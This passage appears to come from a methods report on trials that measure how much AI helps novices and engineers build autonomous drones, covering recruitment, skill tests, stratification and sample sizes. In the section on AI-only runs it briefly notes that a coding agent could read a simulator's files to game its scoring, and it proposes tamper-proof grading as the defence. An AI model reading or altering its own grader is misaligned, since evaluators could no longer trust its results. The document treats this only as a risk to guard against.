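The experiment cannot show whether AI helps students build a drone, because nobody had to wire or fly one. But even on screen, participants have to judge what the AI suggests. In *Ceci N'est Pas un Drone* (2025), participants chose among AI-generated drone designs and did best when they saw only performance figures, without a picture. They also preferred designs that looked conventional and symmetrical. Experienced FPV builders might prefer familiar shapes even more strongly, or they might be better at recognising when an unusual design would work. A drone trial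 could test this by giving hobbyists and students the same AI-generated designs, some of them flawed, and recording which ones they choose to build.

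## Can professional robotics engineers be recruited, and would they show uplift?

Professional robotics engineers know how to do most of the work of building a drone, while hobbyists and students each know part of it. A trial with engineers would therefore test whether AI helps people who could probably finish without it. Engineers are also the closest stand-ins for the technical specialists in an organised group.

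Engineers working without AI would provide a benchmark for how close AI brings novices to skilled performance. Suppose 10% of novices finish a task without AI and 40% finish with it, while 80% of engineers finish without AI. AI would then have closed 30 points of the 70-point gap between novices and engineers, or about 43%.

AI could let engineers finish the same drone sooner, or let them build something they could not build without it. Researchers could measure both, without a ceiling effect, by setting a series of increasingly hard levels, such as following a coloured marker in steady light, following it in changing light, and mapping an unfamiliar hall. Under a time limit, someone who works faster also reaches a higher level, so researchers should record the time taken for each level as well as the highest level reached.

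### Few engineers and little free time

People with slight training are much easier to find than drone professionals. Gupta and colleagues had more than 2,000 registrants to choose from. For *When Large Language Models Meet UAV Projects* (2025), researchers collected the email addresses of 802 people who had contributed to drone software on the code-sharing site GitHub, and also asked industry contacts to take part. They received 55 valid responses, about 7% of the number of addresses, and analysed 52.

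That was a survey, and a building trial would require days of work. If a third of the people willing to answer a survey would also join a trial, researchers would have to contact about 1,750 developers to recruit 40. The response rate could easily be lower. When METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers about AI, only about 2% of the people it emailed responded, although it paid most participants an average of $200. At that rate, the same trial would need about 6,000 emails.

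Many of these professionals also specialise. Of the 52 drone developers, 71% worked on software and only 23% on hardware, and some did both. A trial of the whole build would therefore have to screen for people who can do both, or recruit engineers in pairs.

Recruiting through GitHub favours people who share their code. According to Holder, an aerospace engineer who works on autonomy, much drone control code sits in defence companies' repositories under US export controls. The engineers who write it would be hard to find online and might need their employer's permission to take part.

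Personal contacts are easier to recruit but may not be representative. METR's own staff and their networks answered its survey far more often than strangers did, and METR's staff reported the smallest benefits from AI of any group. METR suspects its staff gave lower estimates because they knew of its earlier finding that programmers overestimate those benefits. Employees of an AI company, such as the participants in the robot-dog experiment, may instead report larger benefits than most people would. A trial that recruits through contacts should report how each person heard about it and how often they use AI.

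Pay is the other obstacle. Forty engineers working 40 hours each at $150 an hour would cost $240,000. If they attended for 156 hours, as the novices in the biology trial did, they would cost $936,000. People with full-time jobs could not attend for that long, so a trial of engineers probably has to fit into a few days.

### Four engineers at an automation firm

The closest evidence on professionals comes from factory robotics. *Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers?* (Fares and Herbold, 2026) studied four engineers at AKE Technologies, a firm that programs robots for its customers' production lines. The engineers had 7 to 14 years' experience with the simulation software they use at work.

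The engineers took part on two days, eight weeks apart. Each day they worked on six kinds of task taken from real projects, three with an AI agent and three without. On the second day they got different versions of the tasks and swapped which three they did with the agent, so that each engineer would try every kind of task both ways. One engineer missed the second day for personal reasons.

The engineers finished 14 of 21 tasks within the time limit without AI, but only 4 of 21 with it. Three of those four tasks involved writing many nearly identical movement routines.

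AKE does not allow cloud models because its customers' code is confidential, so the researchers ran a smaller open-weight model, GPT-OSS 120B, on the firm's own server instead of using the best AI available. The model could read the code but could not see the simulated robot move. When the engineers asked for trivial changes, such as adding a comma, it often rewrote large parts of the program. Its first answers were often a good start, but it drifted away from them as conversations grew longer.

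Experience with AI seemed to matter more than experience with robots, though four engineers provide only weak evidence. The engineer who used AI almost daily finished two tasks with it, the engineer with the most robotics experience finished one, and the engineer who rarely or never used AI finished none.

The study shows that if researchers recruited drone engineers through their employers and let them work on company projects, the result might depend more on the company's IT rules than on what current AI can do. A drone trial could avoid this by using its own drones and laptops, with nothing confidential on them. It would also need to give engineers real practice with the AI first, since at AKE a short introduction was not enough.

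### Programmers who did not want to work without AI

METR's second experiment with programmers shows a different problem, which is that professionals can like AI too much to give it up. The first, in early 2025, found that tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). METR (2026) began the follow-up in August 2025 with 57 experienced open-source developers, 10 of them from the first experiment. They submitted more than 800 tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one.

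| Developers | Estimated effect of AI on time per task | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 10 from the first experiment | 18% less | 38% less to 9% more |
| 47 newly recruited | 4% less | 15% less to 9% more |

Both intervals include zero effect. METR nevertheless thinks the true benefit was probably larger than estimated, partly because some developers declined to join rather than work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put off more people.

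Those who did join could still keep tasks out of the experiment. Between 30% and 50% of developers told METR they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but would take 20 hours by hand.

Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take 10 hours without AI, and AI cuts eight of them to 9 hours and the other two to 1 hour. AI then reduces the total from 100 hours to 74, a saving of 26%. If the developer leaves the two tasks that AI helps with most out of the experiment, the measured total falls from 80 hours to 72, a saving of only 10%.

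Other problems make the estimates harder to interpret. Some developers were less likely to finish tasks that METR had assigned them to do without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. Others worked on something else while an AI agent was running, so they could not say exactly how long a task had taken. The quality of the finished work also sometimes differed. METR reasonably calls its results a likely lower bound, but the results cannot show how far above that bound the true benefit lies.

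### Which redesign would suit drone work?

METR proposes six ways forward. The drone versions and drawbacks in the table are suggestions for adapting them.

| METR's proposal | What it could mean for drones | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter, more intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay | Two or three well-paid days at one site | Little time to build a whole drone from parts |
| Observational data | Records of engineers using AI at work | No control arm, and employers may refuse access |
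| Questionnaires | Engineers estimate how much time AI saves them | People misjudge the benefit |
| Fixed tasks | Everyone gets the same drone and the same goal | The task may not resemble an engineer's usual work |
| Tests of AI working alone | A model programs the drone itself | No evidence about how people use the AI |
| Random assignment of developers instead of tasks | Each engineer has AI for the whole trial or not at all | More people may refuse to join, and the trial needs more of them |

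A short trial with fixed tasks and good pay would suit drone engineers best. If the researchers choose the tasks, engineers cannot hold back the ones that AI helps with most. The tasks also have less need to resemble engineers' normal work in a misuse study, because it tests whether people can reach a particular goal.

It is less clear whether each engineer should work in one arm or both. Engineers might be more willing to join a three-day trial if they had to work without AI for only half of it. Each engineer would also serve as their own comparison, which helps when engineers are scarce. But someone who has watched an AI write a route planner in the morning may be able to write one alone in the afternoon, which would make AI look less useful. Researchers could reduce this effect by giving each engineer two tasks that need different software and randomising the order of the arms. If engineers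 in a pilot still carried over much of what they had learned, researchers would have to keep each person in one arm.

Engineers should also estimate how long each task would take them without AI, before they learn whether they will have it. According to *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, METR's analysis adjusts for such estimates because they predict actual times fairly well. The adjustment removes some of the variation between tasks, which makes the effect of AI easier to detect.

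Engineers with AI should be free to run several agents at once. METR (2026) used an AI judge to estimate how much time seven of its staff saved, from 5,305 records of their work with Claude Code, a coding agent. The estimated speedups ranged from about 1.5 to 13 times, and the person with the highest estimate usually ran more than two agents at once. An experiment that makes people do one small task at a time could miss that advantage.

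METR treats these figures as a soft upper bound, partly because people choose to use AI where they expect it to help. For example, someone who works four times as fast with AI for four hours and gets no benefit from it for another four is 2.5 times as fast overall. Records like these could supplement a drone trial, but the trial would still need a control arm.

Questionnaires have a similar weakness. In METR's survey, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but programmers in METR's first experiment had overestimated the effect of AI on their time by 40 percentage points on average. The survey may be more useful for setting pay. The median respondent said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI for a month. For an engineer earning $12,000 a month, that is about $3,500, or roughly $22 per working hour. METR considers this evidence weak, but it suggests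 engineers may want noticeably more money if they might have to work without AI. Researchers should offer everyone the same higher rate, because paying only the control arm more would give the two arms different incentives.

### When the control team loses Claude

In Project Fetch, Anthropic's robot-dog experiment of August 2025, a team of people who normally program with Claude agreed to work without it. A second team used Claude and took about half as long on the tasks that both teams completed.

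Claude helped most with connecting to the robot and its sensors. Some incorrect online advice about this led the control team to abandon the easiest method. The team took until near the end of the day to get usable data from the lidar, a sensor that measures distances with a laser.

Part of the gap between the teams may have come from the control team losing a familiar tool. Every member of that team told Anthropic it felt strange to work without Claude, and some felt their coding skills had become less sharp. People who had never relied on AI might have worked faster. No such team was tested, but if one had needed, say, 300 minutes for work that took the control team 361 and the Claude team 181, Claude would have saved 40% of the time instead of 50%.

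Whether a control arm that is out of practice working without AI biases the result depends on the question. If a government wants to know what AI has added to a traditional engineer's abilities, such a control arm makes the uplift look too large. But an AI company may want to know what would happen if it cut off an engineer who already depends on its model, in which case losing a familiar tool is part of the effect to measure. A drone trial could include engineers with different AI habits and give the control arm a day of practice without AI before the timed work.

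The times also don't reflect differences in what the teams produced. The control team was faster at writing a program to steer the robot and at working out the robot's position, but its steering program relied on occasional still images. The Claude team's program showed live video and was much easier to use. The Claude team wrote about nine times as much code, some of it for side projects. With only one team in each arm, a single bad decision could account for much of the difference.

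### Does human skill still affect the outcome?

Before the 2025 experiment, Anthropic tested whether Claude Opus 4.1, its best model at the time, could do the tasks alone. It could not, and like the control team, it got stuck connecting to the robot. People and the model therefore achieved more together than either did alone.

By June 2026 this was no longer true for most of the tasks. In Phase Two of the project, Anthropic ran Claude Opus 4.7 three times without a human programmer. On the four tasks that both human teams had completed, the model averaged 9 minutes 35 seconds, compared with 181 minutes for the team with Claude and 361 minutes for the team without. It also wrote about 1,000 lines of code, compared with more than 10,000 for the team with Claude.

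The model moved the robot into position but could not control the push well enough to retrieve the ball. People had managed this with a hand controller after some practice, because they could see the ball going off course and correct the next push. A researcher with more robotics experience than the original volunteers then programmed the robot to fetch the ball by itself. Anthropic does not say how long this took or whether the researcher used Claude, so the result shows that robotics skill still helped but not how much.

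Drone tests show a related weakness. In *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs as Generalist Vision-Language-Action Agents for Drone Control* (2026), a team at NAVER Cloud had AI models control drones directly. The leading models succeeded most often overall but responded too slowly to keep up with moving targets. A novice might still ask the AI to steer, while an engineer would know to have it write fast control software instead.

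Newer coding agents can also design the hardware, but combining everything in one machine remains hard. *RoboBuilder* (Nehme, Nam and colleagues, 2026) had four agents design and program small wheeled or walking robots to cross obstacles. In simulation, the agents solved 98% of the easiest tasks and 48% of the hardest. When each agent had to design a single robot to cross all ten of the easiest obstacles, the best robot crossed only six. An engineer may therefore still add a lot on a drone whose frame, sensors and software have to work together, even if an AI can handle each part separately.

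### Running the AI alone beside the human arms

Project Fetch cannot show whether people would help or hinder the newer model, because the human teams never worked with it. A drone trial could test this by adding an AI-only reference run, in which the AI arm's model attempts the same task without a skilled person directing it.

The invented figures below show how the run would change the interpretation of a trial.

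| Who does the task | Success without AI | Success with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Novices | 5% | 70% |
| Robotics engineers | 80% | 92% |
| AI alone | Not applicable | 70% |

The uplift is 65 percentage points for novices and 12 for engineers. But novices with AI do no better than the AI alone, so their own skill adds nothing measurable. Engineers with AI have a success rate 22 points higher than the AI alone, which suggests that their expertise still matters. If the AI alone had succeeded only 20% of the time, the novices' 70% success rate with AI would mean they were contributing a lot, perhaps by noticing faults the model missed.

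AI alone could also do better than people using AI, as it often did when novices answered biology questions at a computer. The novices' result would then understate what a threat actor could achieve by letting the AI work alone.

Such tests already exist for drone software. Holder's DroneBench consists of four simulated tasks, most of which took Holder an hour or two. The best models of early 2026 succeeded more than half the time. *RLE-Bench* (2026) also tests coding agents working alone, and it covers more of the work that robot-learning engineers do.

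A drone trial would also need real hardware, because designs that work in simulation can fail in reality. In *RoboBuilder*, none of the first 15 robots that passed in simulation crossed the real course. An agent then corrected the simulator using measurements and videos of real robots. After that, 73% of the new designs that passed the two easier levels in simulation also worked in reality. The share rose to 93% after the agents saw videos of their failures and redesigned the robots.

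Nehme and colleagues built the robots by hand, and a drone trial could similarly use a technician to do the physical work for the AI. The technician would follow the model's instructions for connecting parts and taking photographs, and report what happened. The technician should stop anything unsafe but should not diagnose faults or suggest improvements, because the run would then also measure the technician's skill.

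The AI should have the same parts, budget and time limit as the human groups. Researchers also need to prevent it from accessing the scoring system. *Embodied First Exam* (2026), a robotics test for coding agents, has rules about what an agent may access, because an agent that can run any program could read the simulator's files. The test uses a program that the agent cannot change to grade each attempt.

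One run is not enough because the same model can succeed once and fail the next time. Even three successes out of three are consistent with a true success rate of only about 30%, while 20 out of 20 would suggest a rate above about 80%. Researchers should also fix the opening prompt in advance. It is worth trying both an expert's prompt, to see what the model can do, and a novice's, to see what it does for someone who knows little.

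The human arms are still needed alongside the AI-only run, because uplift depends on what people achieve without AI. But the AI-only run is much easier to repeat when a new model appears. Luca Righetti, who helped run the eight-week biology trial, writes in a post for METR that four new frontier models came out during the trial. If a new model did much better alone than earlier ones, that would be a good reason to repeat the human trial.

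### Studying teams of experts

Righetti argues that researchers should start piloting studies of expert uplift now. The biology trial tested only novices, so it could not show whether AI would help a team of experts develop something new. Such a development might be unlikely but very harmful.

He expects such studies to be substantially harder because expert teams are harder to recruit than novices, success is harder to define for new research than for established procedures, and research with dangerous uses needs closer oversight.

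Finding a date for a drone study with professional engineers could be difficult. If each of four suitable engineers had a 30% chance of being free in a given week, independently of the others, all four would be free less than 1% of the time. Scoring would be simple if the task were to make a drone follow a marker, but a new design might be better in some ways and worse in others. Researchers would need to agree on the criteria in advance and have outside engineers judge the designs without knowing which teams had used AI. They would also need to choose a harmless problem and decide who would review the results before publication, since a real advance by experts could help a threat actor.

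Righetti thinks the shortage of people who can run such trials well is a bigger obstacle than money. The biology trial took a team of four more than a year. It cost $1.9 million, which he considers comparable to the cost of leading biology benchmarks.

The case for expert teams is weaker for drones than for biology. Holder argues that a single drone can do only limited harm, and that someone motivated enough could have learned to write the software even in 2022. If so, experts may have less to gain from AI, and a small gain matters less than it would for a biological weapon. A full trial of expert teams would be hard to justify before anyone has tested individual engineers, but a pilot with a few pairs could test whether the recruitment and scoring methods work.

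## How should prior skill be measured?

Whichever cohort they recruit, researchers need to measure each person's skill before the work begins so they can decide who is eligible, balance the two arms and find out whether AI helps some people more than others. They could use job titles, years of experience, self-ratings, written tests or short practical tasks.

### Job titles, years and self-ratings

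Job titles and years of experience are the easiest measures to collect, but they hide large differences in hands-on practice. Of two people who have each spent five years in the FPV hobby, one may have built two drones and the other forty.

Software researchers have often relied on such measures anyway, or reported none. In *Measuring Programming Experience*, Feigenspan, Kästner and colleagues reviewed 161 papers from 2001 to 2010 on how people understand programs. Of these, 47 measured experience by years of programming, 19 by education and 12 by self-ratings. Just over half (84) either did not mention programming experience or did not explain how it was measured.

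Self-ratings may measure skill better than years of experience. In *Correlates of Programmer Efficacy and Their Link to Experience* (2022), researchers recorded the eye movements and brain activity of 37 people as they read up to 32 short pieces of Java code. The usual measures of experience predicted performance poorly, while self-ratings and signs of eagerness to learn were fairly accurate.

This is surprising, because people are generally mediocre judges of their own abilities. *Do People Have Insight Into Their Abilities?* (Zell and Krizan, 2014) combined 22 meta-analyses covering schoolwork, jobs, sport, medicine and other fields. The average correlation between self-ratings and performance was 0.29, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. If both follow a bell curve, a person whose self-rating is in the top half has about a 59% chance of performing in the top half, compared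 with 50% by chance.

The correlation was higher for specific questions (0.28) than for general ones (0.18), higher for simple tasks (0.32) than for complex ones (0.20), and slightly higher for familiar tasks than for unfamiliar ones. Each comparison rests on only two to seven meta-analyses, but they suggest that novices' self-ratings would be a poor guide in a drone trial, since building a drone is complex and unfamiliar to them.

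The highest correlation between self-rated and measured skill, 0.63, was for language skills. Zell and Krizan think this is because language learners get constant feedback and the right answers are clear. Programmers also get constant feedback, because a program either runs or fails, which may be why they rate themselves fairly accurately. In *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, Anand and Idan (2026) asked 179 students, most of them in engineering, to rate their technical knowledge. The ratings correlated with test scores at 0.71 for machine learning and 0.60 for LLMs.

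The wording of the question matters too. Feigenspan and colleagues gave 128 second-year students a questionnaire, then 40 minutes to work through ten programming tasks. Of 18 questionnaire items, they identified two as the best indicators of performance: students' ratings of their own experience compared with their classmates', and their experience with logic programming, a specialised style. Because these two items were chosen from 18 using a single sample, they may predict performance less well in another.

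Participants' ratings of themselves against their classmates can't be compared across cohorts. An average computer science student and an average mechanical engineering student would both call themselves average, although the computer science student can probably program much better. Concrete questions, such as how many aircraft someone has built without help, avoid this problem.

### Written tests and chatbots

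Asking participants to rate their own skill can work about as well as giving them a written test. *Exploring the value of student self evaluation in introductory programming* (Duran, Sorva and Hellas) found that, in an introductory programming course, a short self-evaluation correlated with a program-writing exam about as well as an established knowledge test did, though both correlations were only moderate.

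But those students had little reason to misreport their skill, whereas applicants for a paid trial may have one. They may exaggerate to get a place among the robotics engineers or hide what they know to get one among the novices. A test can expose exaggeration, but anyone can fail on purpose. Researchers can make hiding skill harder by collecting each applicant's history before revealing which answers qualify, and by asking about it again in person.

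Online tests are now a weak check on whether applicants exaggerate their skill. A typical screening question for programmers asks what a few lines of code will print. Models that can write working flight software can answer it in seconds, so a correct answer given at home no longer shows that the applicant can program. A time limit helps little, because pasting the question into a chatbot may be quicker than reading it. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* warns that AI tools can mask the quality of participants in this way.

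An online form is useful for checking age, availability and experience, but any test score that affects eligibility should come from a supervised session on a study laptop without access to AI.

### A proposed set of tests

The tests below are a new proposal that no study has tried. They take a little over two hours and involve only hobby electronics, classroom exercises and a flight simulator. Participants would take the first six tests without AI, attend the AI training, take the AI literacy test, and then be randomly assigned.

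| Test | What participants do | What it measures | Score | Why it must come before random assignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electronics and soldering (20 minutes) | Answer five questions about a circuit diagram, then solder ten joints on a practice board | Basic electronics and hand skill | One point per correct answer and per sound joint | Building a drone gives people soldering practice |
| Fault-finding (15 minutes) | Find three planted faults in a battery-powered fan, using a meter | Reasoning from a symptom to its cause | Faults found, then time taken | The AI arm may learn how to find faults from the model |
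| Programming (25 minutes) | Predict what short programs print, then repair one | Reading and correcting code | Correct answers | People may learn from AI-written code, or lose practice by relying on it |
| Control and computer vision (15 minutes) | Answer picture questions, such as which graph shows a heater overshooting its target temperature | Ideas behind autonomy software | Correct answers | A model may explain these ideas during the software task |
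| Simulator flying (15 minutes) | Practise for five minutes, then fly a slow course | Piloting | Gates passed minus collisions, over the last two flights | Test flights during the trial give people practice |
| General reasoning (20 minutes) | Complete a series of visual patterns | Solving unfamiliar problems | Score against population norms | People who leave early would have no score |
| AI literacy (20 minutes) | Use a model to set an unfamiliar heating timer without its manual, then mark the errors in a prepared AI answer | Getting useful work from AI and spotting its errors | Correct settings plus errors found, minus false alarms | The AI arm gets weeks of practice |

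For the programming test, researchers could adapt the questionnaire and tasks from the study of 128 students. Both are free to download from Siegmund's project page, *Measuring Programming Experience*. The tasks use Java and suit students who have taken several programming courses, so most novices would score zero. Adding much easier questions would avoid this floor effect. The original set includes two harder tasks meant to pick out the most experienced students, but robotics engineers would probably need several more.

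The AI literacy test asks participants to set a physical timer because nearly everyone would get full marks on a written problem. Current models can solve most short written problems from a single pasted prompt. To set the timer, participants have to photograph it, describe what it does and check whether the model's advice worked, as they would with a drone's wiring.

Researchers should keep the seven scores separate. A hobbyist who solders well but can't program and a programmer who has never soldered could have the same total, yet they would need help with different parts of the job. Two assessors should score the soldering independently, because judging whether a joint is sound takes some interpretation.

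The tests would add little to the cost of a long trial. Testing 300 applicants to fill 150 places would take 650 participant-hours and cost about $18,000 at $28 an hour. Wages for an eight-week trial like the one in biology could be more than 30 times that.

### When a test teaches the task

For some novices, the soldering test would be their first time soldering. Both arms would get this practice, but it could still raise the control group's success rate and so change the measured uplift.

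Suppose taking the tests raises novices' success rate without AI from 5% to 10%, and AI triples the odds of success either way. AI would then raise the success rate by 9 percentage points (from 5% to about 14%) among novices who hadn't taken the tests, and by 15 points (from 10% to 25%) among those who had. The trial would therefore overstate the uplift for novices who had never taken such tests.

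Researchers can limit how much a skill test affects later performance by using devices and programs that don't appear in the main task, and by not telling participants their scores or the right answers. They should also not reuse its questions in the final assessment. Anand and Idan repeated several questions from their first exam in their last one, so some students may have remembered or looked up those particular topics.

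A pilot could check whether the skill tests themselves teach participants enough to matter. Researchers would randomly give half the participants the full set of tests and the other half only a questionnaire, then compare how the two halves do on the drone task without AI. With 20 people in each half, the pilot would detect only a large effect. If researchers found one, they could replace the soldering test with photographs of good and bad joints, which would teach less but would not measure hand skill.

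### What the biology trial measured

Hong and colleagues measured prior skill with a questionnaire. Participants could score up to six points for experience in each of five kinds of laboratory work, for a maximum of 30. The average score was 4.4 in the control arm and 5.0 in the AI arm. Participants also answered questions about their confidence in their abilities, their perfectionism, and how useful and easy to use they found LLMs. The only ability test measured nonverbal reasoning.

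Participants filled in the questionnaires in the fifth session and took the reasoning test at the end of the trial. Both came after random assignment, which was a weakness. Participants reported more experience with pipetting than with any other technique, but by the fifth session they had been practising it for days, so some of that "prior" experience may have come from the trial itself. The trial is less likely to have changed people's reasoning ability, but 26 of the 153 participants never took the test, and many of them had probably left.

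Hong and colleagues could examine the role of prior skill only for cell culture, because too few people succeeded at the later tasks. In the control arm, each one-standard-deviation increase in reasoning score multiplied the odds of success by 1.95 (95% confidence interval 1.11 to 3.44), equivalent to going from a 50% chance of success to about 66%. The estimate in the AI arm was almost the same, at 1.84, though its confidence interval just included 1, or no effect. Reasoning ability therefore seems to have helped people about equally with and without AI.

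Prior biology experience had almost no relationship with success (odds ratio 1.02 across the two arms). The most likely reason is that everyone had met the same limit of two weeks' laboratory experience, so participants differed too little for experience to matter. The questionnaire may also have been a poor measure of experience.

The trial also found no clear sign that biology experience changed the effect of AI, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a large difference. In cell culture overall, AI multiplied the odds of success by about 1.8. Each extra standard deviation of experience multiplied that figure by an estimated 0.68, with an interval from 0.34 to 1.36. For someone with one standard deviation more experience than average, AI might therefore multiply the odds by anything from about 0.6, a harm, to about 2.4, a large benefit.

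A trial with 150 participants would measure the difference in uplift between more and less experienced people much less precisely than it measures overall uplift. Suppose researchers split the participants into a more experienced half and a less experienced half and estimate uplift in each. Each estimate uses half as many people, which doubles its variance (the square of its typical error). Subtracting one estimate from the other adds their variances, which doubles the variance again. The difference therefore has four times the variance of the overall uplift estimate, so the trial would need about 600 people to measure it as precisely as it now measures the overall effect. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* gives the same rule of thumb.

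A drone trial with a single cohort would have too few people and too narrow a range of skill. Researchers who want to know whether AI helps skilled builders less would learn more from comparing novices with robotics engineers than from comparing novices who differ only slightly in skill.

### AI literacy

Skill with AI should be measured separately because it may affect only one arm of the study. Prompting skill is useful mainly to participants who have a chatbot, whereas soldering skill helps participants in both arms.

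The evidence on how much prior skill matters is mixed. Anand and Idan asked students to study how LLMs work for at least three hours a day over three days. One group could use only the free version of ChatGPT, and the other could use anything except LLMs. The ChatGPT group averaged 56% on the final exam and the other group 48%. Students who were good at using AI benefited more from it, but the benefit didn't clearly vary with their grades or earlier exam scores.

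That result is less certain than it looks, partly because it is unclear how the paper measured AI skill. It first lists AI skill among the things students rated for themselves, then says the measure came from their behaviour. The exam was also about LLMs, and people who use them well may find it easier to learn how they work. More than twice as many students dropped out of the group without LLMs, and the analysis leaves out all dropouts.

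The biology trial is weak evidence for the opposite. Hong and colleagues estimated that the benefit of AI was multiplied by 0.57 for each additional standard deviation of LLM experience, but the interval ran from 0.28 to 1.16. Participants reported their own experience, and all of them had taken the four-hour course, which may have narrowed the differences between them.

Both measures may have missed the skill that matters, which is skill at using LLMs. Liking AI is a poor substitute for that skill, since preferring to study with LLMs correlated at only 0.26 with skill at using them among Anand and Idan's students. In the proposed tests, people therefore use a model instead of reporting how often they use one.

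Practitioners interviewed by Paskov and colleagues deal with AI literacy by screening for it, training participants, stratifying (balancing the arms within groups of similar skill) or adjusting for it in the analysis. The first three also affect which real users the trial represents.

| Approach | Real user it represents | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Admit only people who rarely use AI | Someone who turns to AI for the first time | Such people are becoming rarer, and the result may soon be out of date |
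| Admit only people who use AI well | A threat actor who already works with AI every day | Uplift may be larger than for most people |
| Train everyone before random assignment | Someone who has taken the time to learn, or an ordinary user a few years from now | A short course may not be enough |
| Admit a range of people and stratify | A mix of users, with a separate estimate for each level of skill | Each separate estimate is less precise |

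Whether to train participants to use AI or screen out experienced users depends on the decision the trial will inform. One interviewee told Paskov and colleagues that people often confuse two questions: how well people can use AI for a task today, and how well they would do a few years after a model's release, once they had become better at using it. An AI company deciding whether to release a model needs to answer the second, so training is more useful than screening.

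Training and stratifying also work well together. Researchers could train everyone, then test their AI literacy and stratify by the score, because a test after the training measures the skill participants will take into the trial. To screen by AI literacy instead, they would have to test it before the training. Hong and colleagues suggest that future trials train people more thoroughly and more often than theirs did. A threat actor with seven months to spend on a drone would get far more than four hours of practice.

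Written guidance may partly make up for weak AI skills. Anand and Idan gave some novices in the ChatGPT group a list of topics to study in a recommended order. These novices averaged 45% on the exam, compared with 38% for those who had only ChatGPT, and the list seemed to help those with the weakest AI skills most. Neither result was statistically significant. A list of building steps might likewise hide differences in AI literacy in a drone trial, so researchers should provide one only if a real builder would have it.

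### Stratified randomisation

In a small trial, random assignment can leave the arms unequal by chance. Suppose 12 of 40 participants can program, and researchers randomly put 20 people in each arm. There is about an 8% chance that one arm will get at least nine of the 12 programmers.

If programmers have a 60% chance of completing the task without AI and everyone else has a 10% chance, the expected success rate would be 32.5% in the arm with nine programmers and 17.5% in the arm with three. The trial would seem to show a 15-percentage-point difference even if AI had no effect.

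Stratified randomisation prevents this. Researchers divide participants into groups with similar scores, called strata, and then randomise within each stratum. They can do this in blocks of four, with two people from each block going to each arm. Six of the 12 programmers would then go to each arm. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends blocks of this kind for trials with fewer than 500 people, with strata based on AI literacy and expertise in the subject.

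Stratifying by too many scores leaves too few people in each stratum to balance the arms. Dividing people into high and low scorers on all seven tests would create 128 strata, or about one person per stratum in a trial of 150. For a drone trial, programming and AI literacy are probably the best two scores to use, and they would create only four strata. Hong and colleagues stratified only by morning or afternoon attendance, to make sure there was enough laboratory space. Their arms were still similar, which is more likely with 153 people than with 40.

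### Adjusting for earlier scores

Researchers can also use the scores in the analysis, through covariate adjustment. They compare each participant's performance with the performance predicted from their earlier score, then check whether the AI arm exceeded its predicted performance by more than the control arm did. This reduces the noise from differences in prior skill.

Suppose researchers score each finished drone out of 100, and the scores within each arm have a standard deviation of 20, or a variance of 400. A pre-test that correlates at 0.6 with the final score accounts for 0.6², or 36%, of that variance, leaving a variance of 256, or a standard deviation of 16. The number of participants a trial needs is proportional to the variance, so a trial that would need 200 people without the pre-test needs 128 with it. A self-rating with the average correlation of 0.29 would remove only about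 8% of the variance, and the trial would still need about 183 people.

The saving is usually smaller when the outcome is pass or fail, and very small when almost everyone fails. It also depends on how much participants differ within a cohort. If nearly all novices score zero on the programming test, it can't predict which of them will do well. The reasoning test may be more useful for novices, since people who have never built anything still differ in how well they solve unfamiliar problems. A pilot would show which tests predict performance in each cohort.

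Researchers should choose which scores to adjust for before they see the results. Otherwise, they could try several combinations and report the one they like best. They should also avoid adjusting for anything measured after random assignment. For example, if AI makes people better at finding faults by the third week, adjusting for a fault-finding test from that week would remove part of the effect the trial is meant to measure.

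## How many participants are needed to detect uplift?

The number of participants a trial needs depends mainly on how often people succeed without AI and how large an effect the researchers want to detect. A good pre-test can cut that number by about a third.

### The sample-size formula

Hickey, Grant and colleagues (2018), in *Statistical primer*, give a standard formula for comparing two success rates. For a test that looks only for a benefit, it becomes:

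n = [z₁ √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + z₂ √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here *n* is the number of people in each arm, *p₁* is the control success rate, *p₂* is the success rate with AI, and *p̄* is the average of the two rates.

*z₁* depends on how strong the evidence must be before researchers call a difference statistically significant. For a one-sided 5% test, *z₁* is 1.645. If AI had no effect, researchers using this test would wrongly find a benefit about 5% of the time. *z₂* depends on statistical power, the chance of detecting the effect if it is real. It is 0.842 for 80% power and 1.282 for 90%.

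The two square roots describe how much the measured difference varies by chance, first if AI has no effect and then if it has the expected effect. The formula divides by the square of the effect, so detecting an effect half as large takes roughly four times as many participants.

Hickey and colleagues advise researchers to look for the smallest difference that would matter in practice. Statistics can't determine that difference, and in medicine clinicians judge it. In a misuse study, it might be the smallest uplift that would lead a company to add safeguards or delay a model's release.

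### The plan for the biology trial

Before their trial of novices in the laboratory, Hong and colleagues used pilot work to estimate that 18.8% of the control arm and 40.4% of the AI arm would complete the core tasks. They chose a one-sided 5% test and 90% power. The numerator of the formula is then (1.645 × 0.646 + 1.282 × 0.627)², or about 3.48. Dividing by the square of the difference between the two rates, 0.216², gives 74.6, so the trial needed about 75 people per arm. They aimed to enrol 160 people in total to allow for dropouts, and enrolled 153.

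But only 6.6% of the control arm succeeded. Even doubling that rate to 13.2% would be a gain of only 6.6 percentage points, and detecting it under the same assumptions would take about 349 people per arm, or 698 in total.

The table applies the formula to these figures and others, always with a one-sided 5% test and 90% power.

| Basis for the figures | Success without AI | Success with AI | People per arm |
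|---|---|---|---|
| The trial's plan | 18.8% | 40.4% | 75 |
| Forecasts by subject experts and superforecasters | 12% | 27% | 118 |
| The observed control rate, doubled | 6.6% | 13.2% | 349 |
| Odds tripled, very hard task | 2% | 6% | 410 |
| Odds tripled, moderately hard task | 30% | 56% | 61 |
| Odds tripled, easy task | 90% | 96% | 308 |

The last three rows use the invented success rates from the earlier discussion of floor and ceiling effects. The very hard task needs almost seven times as many people as the moderately hard one.

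The formula is only approximate when very few people succeed, so Hong and colleagues switched from the test they first registered to Fisher's exact test, which remains valid with small counts. They switched before they knew which participants were in which arm.

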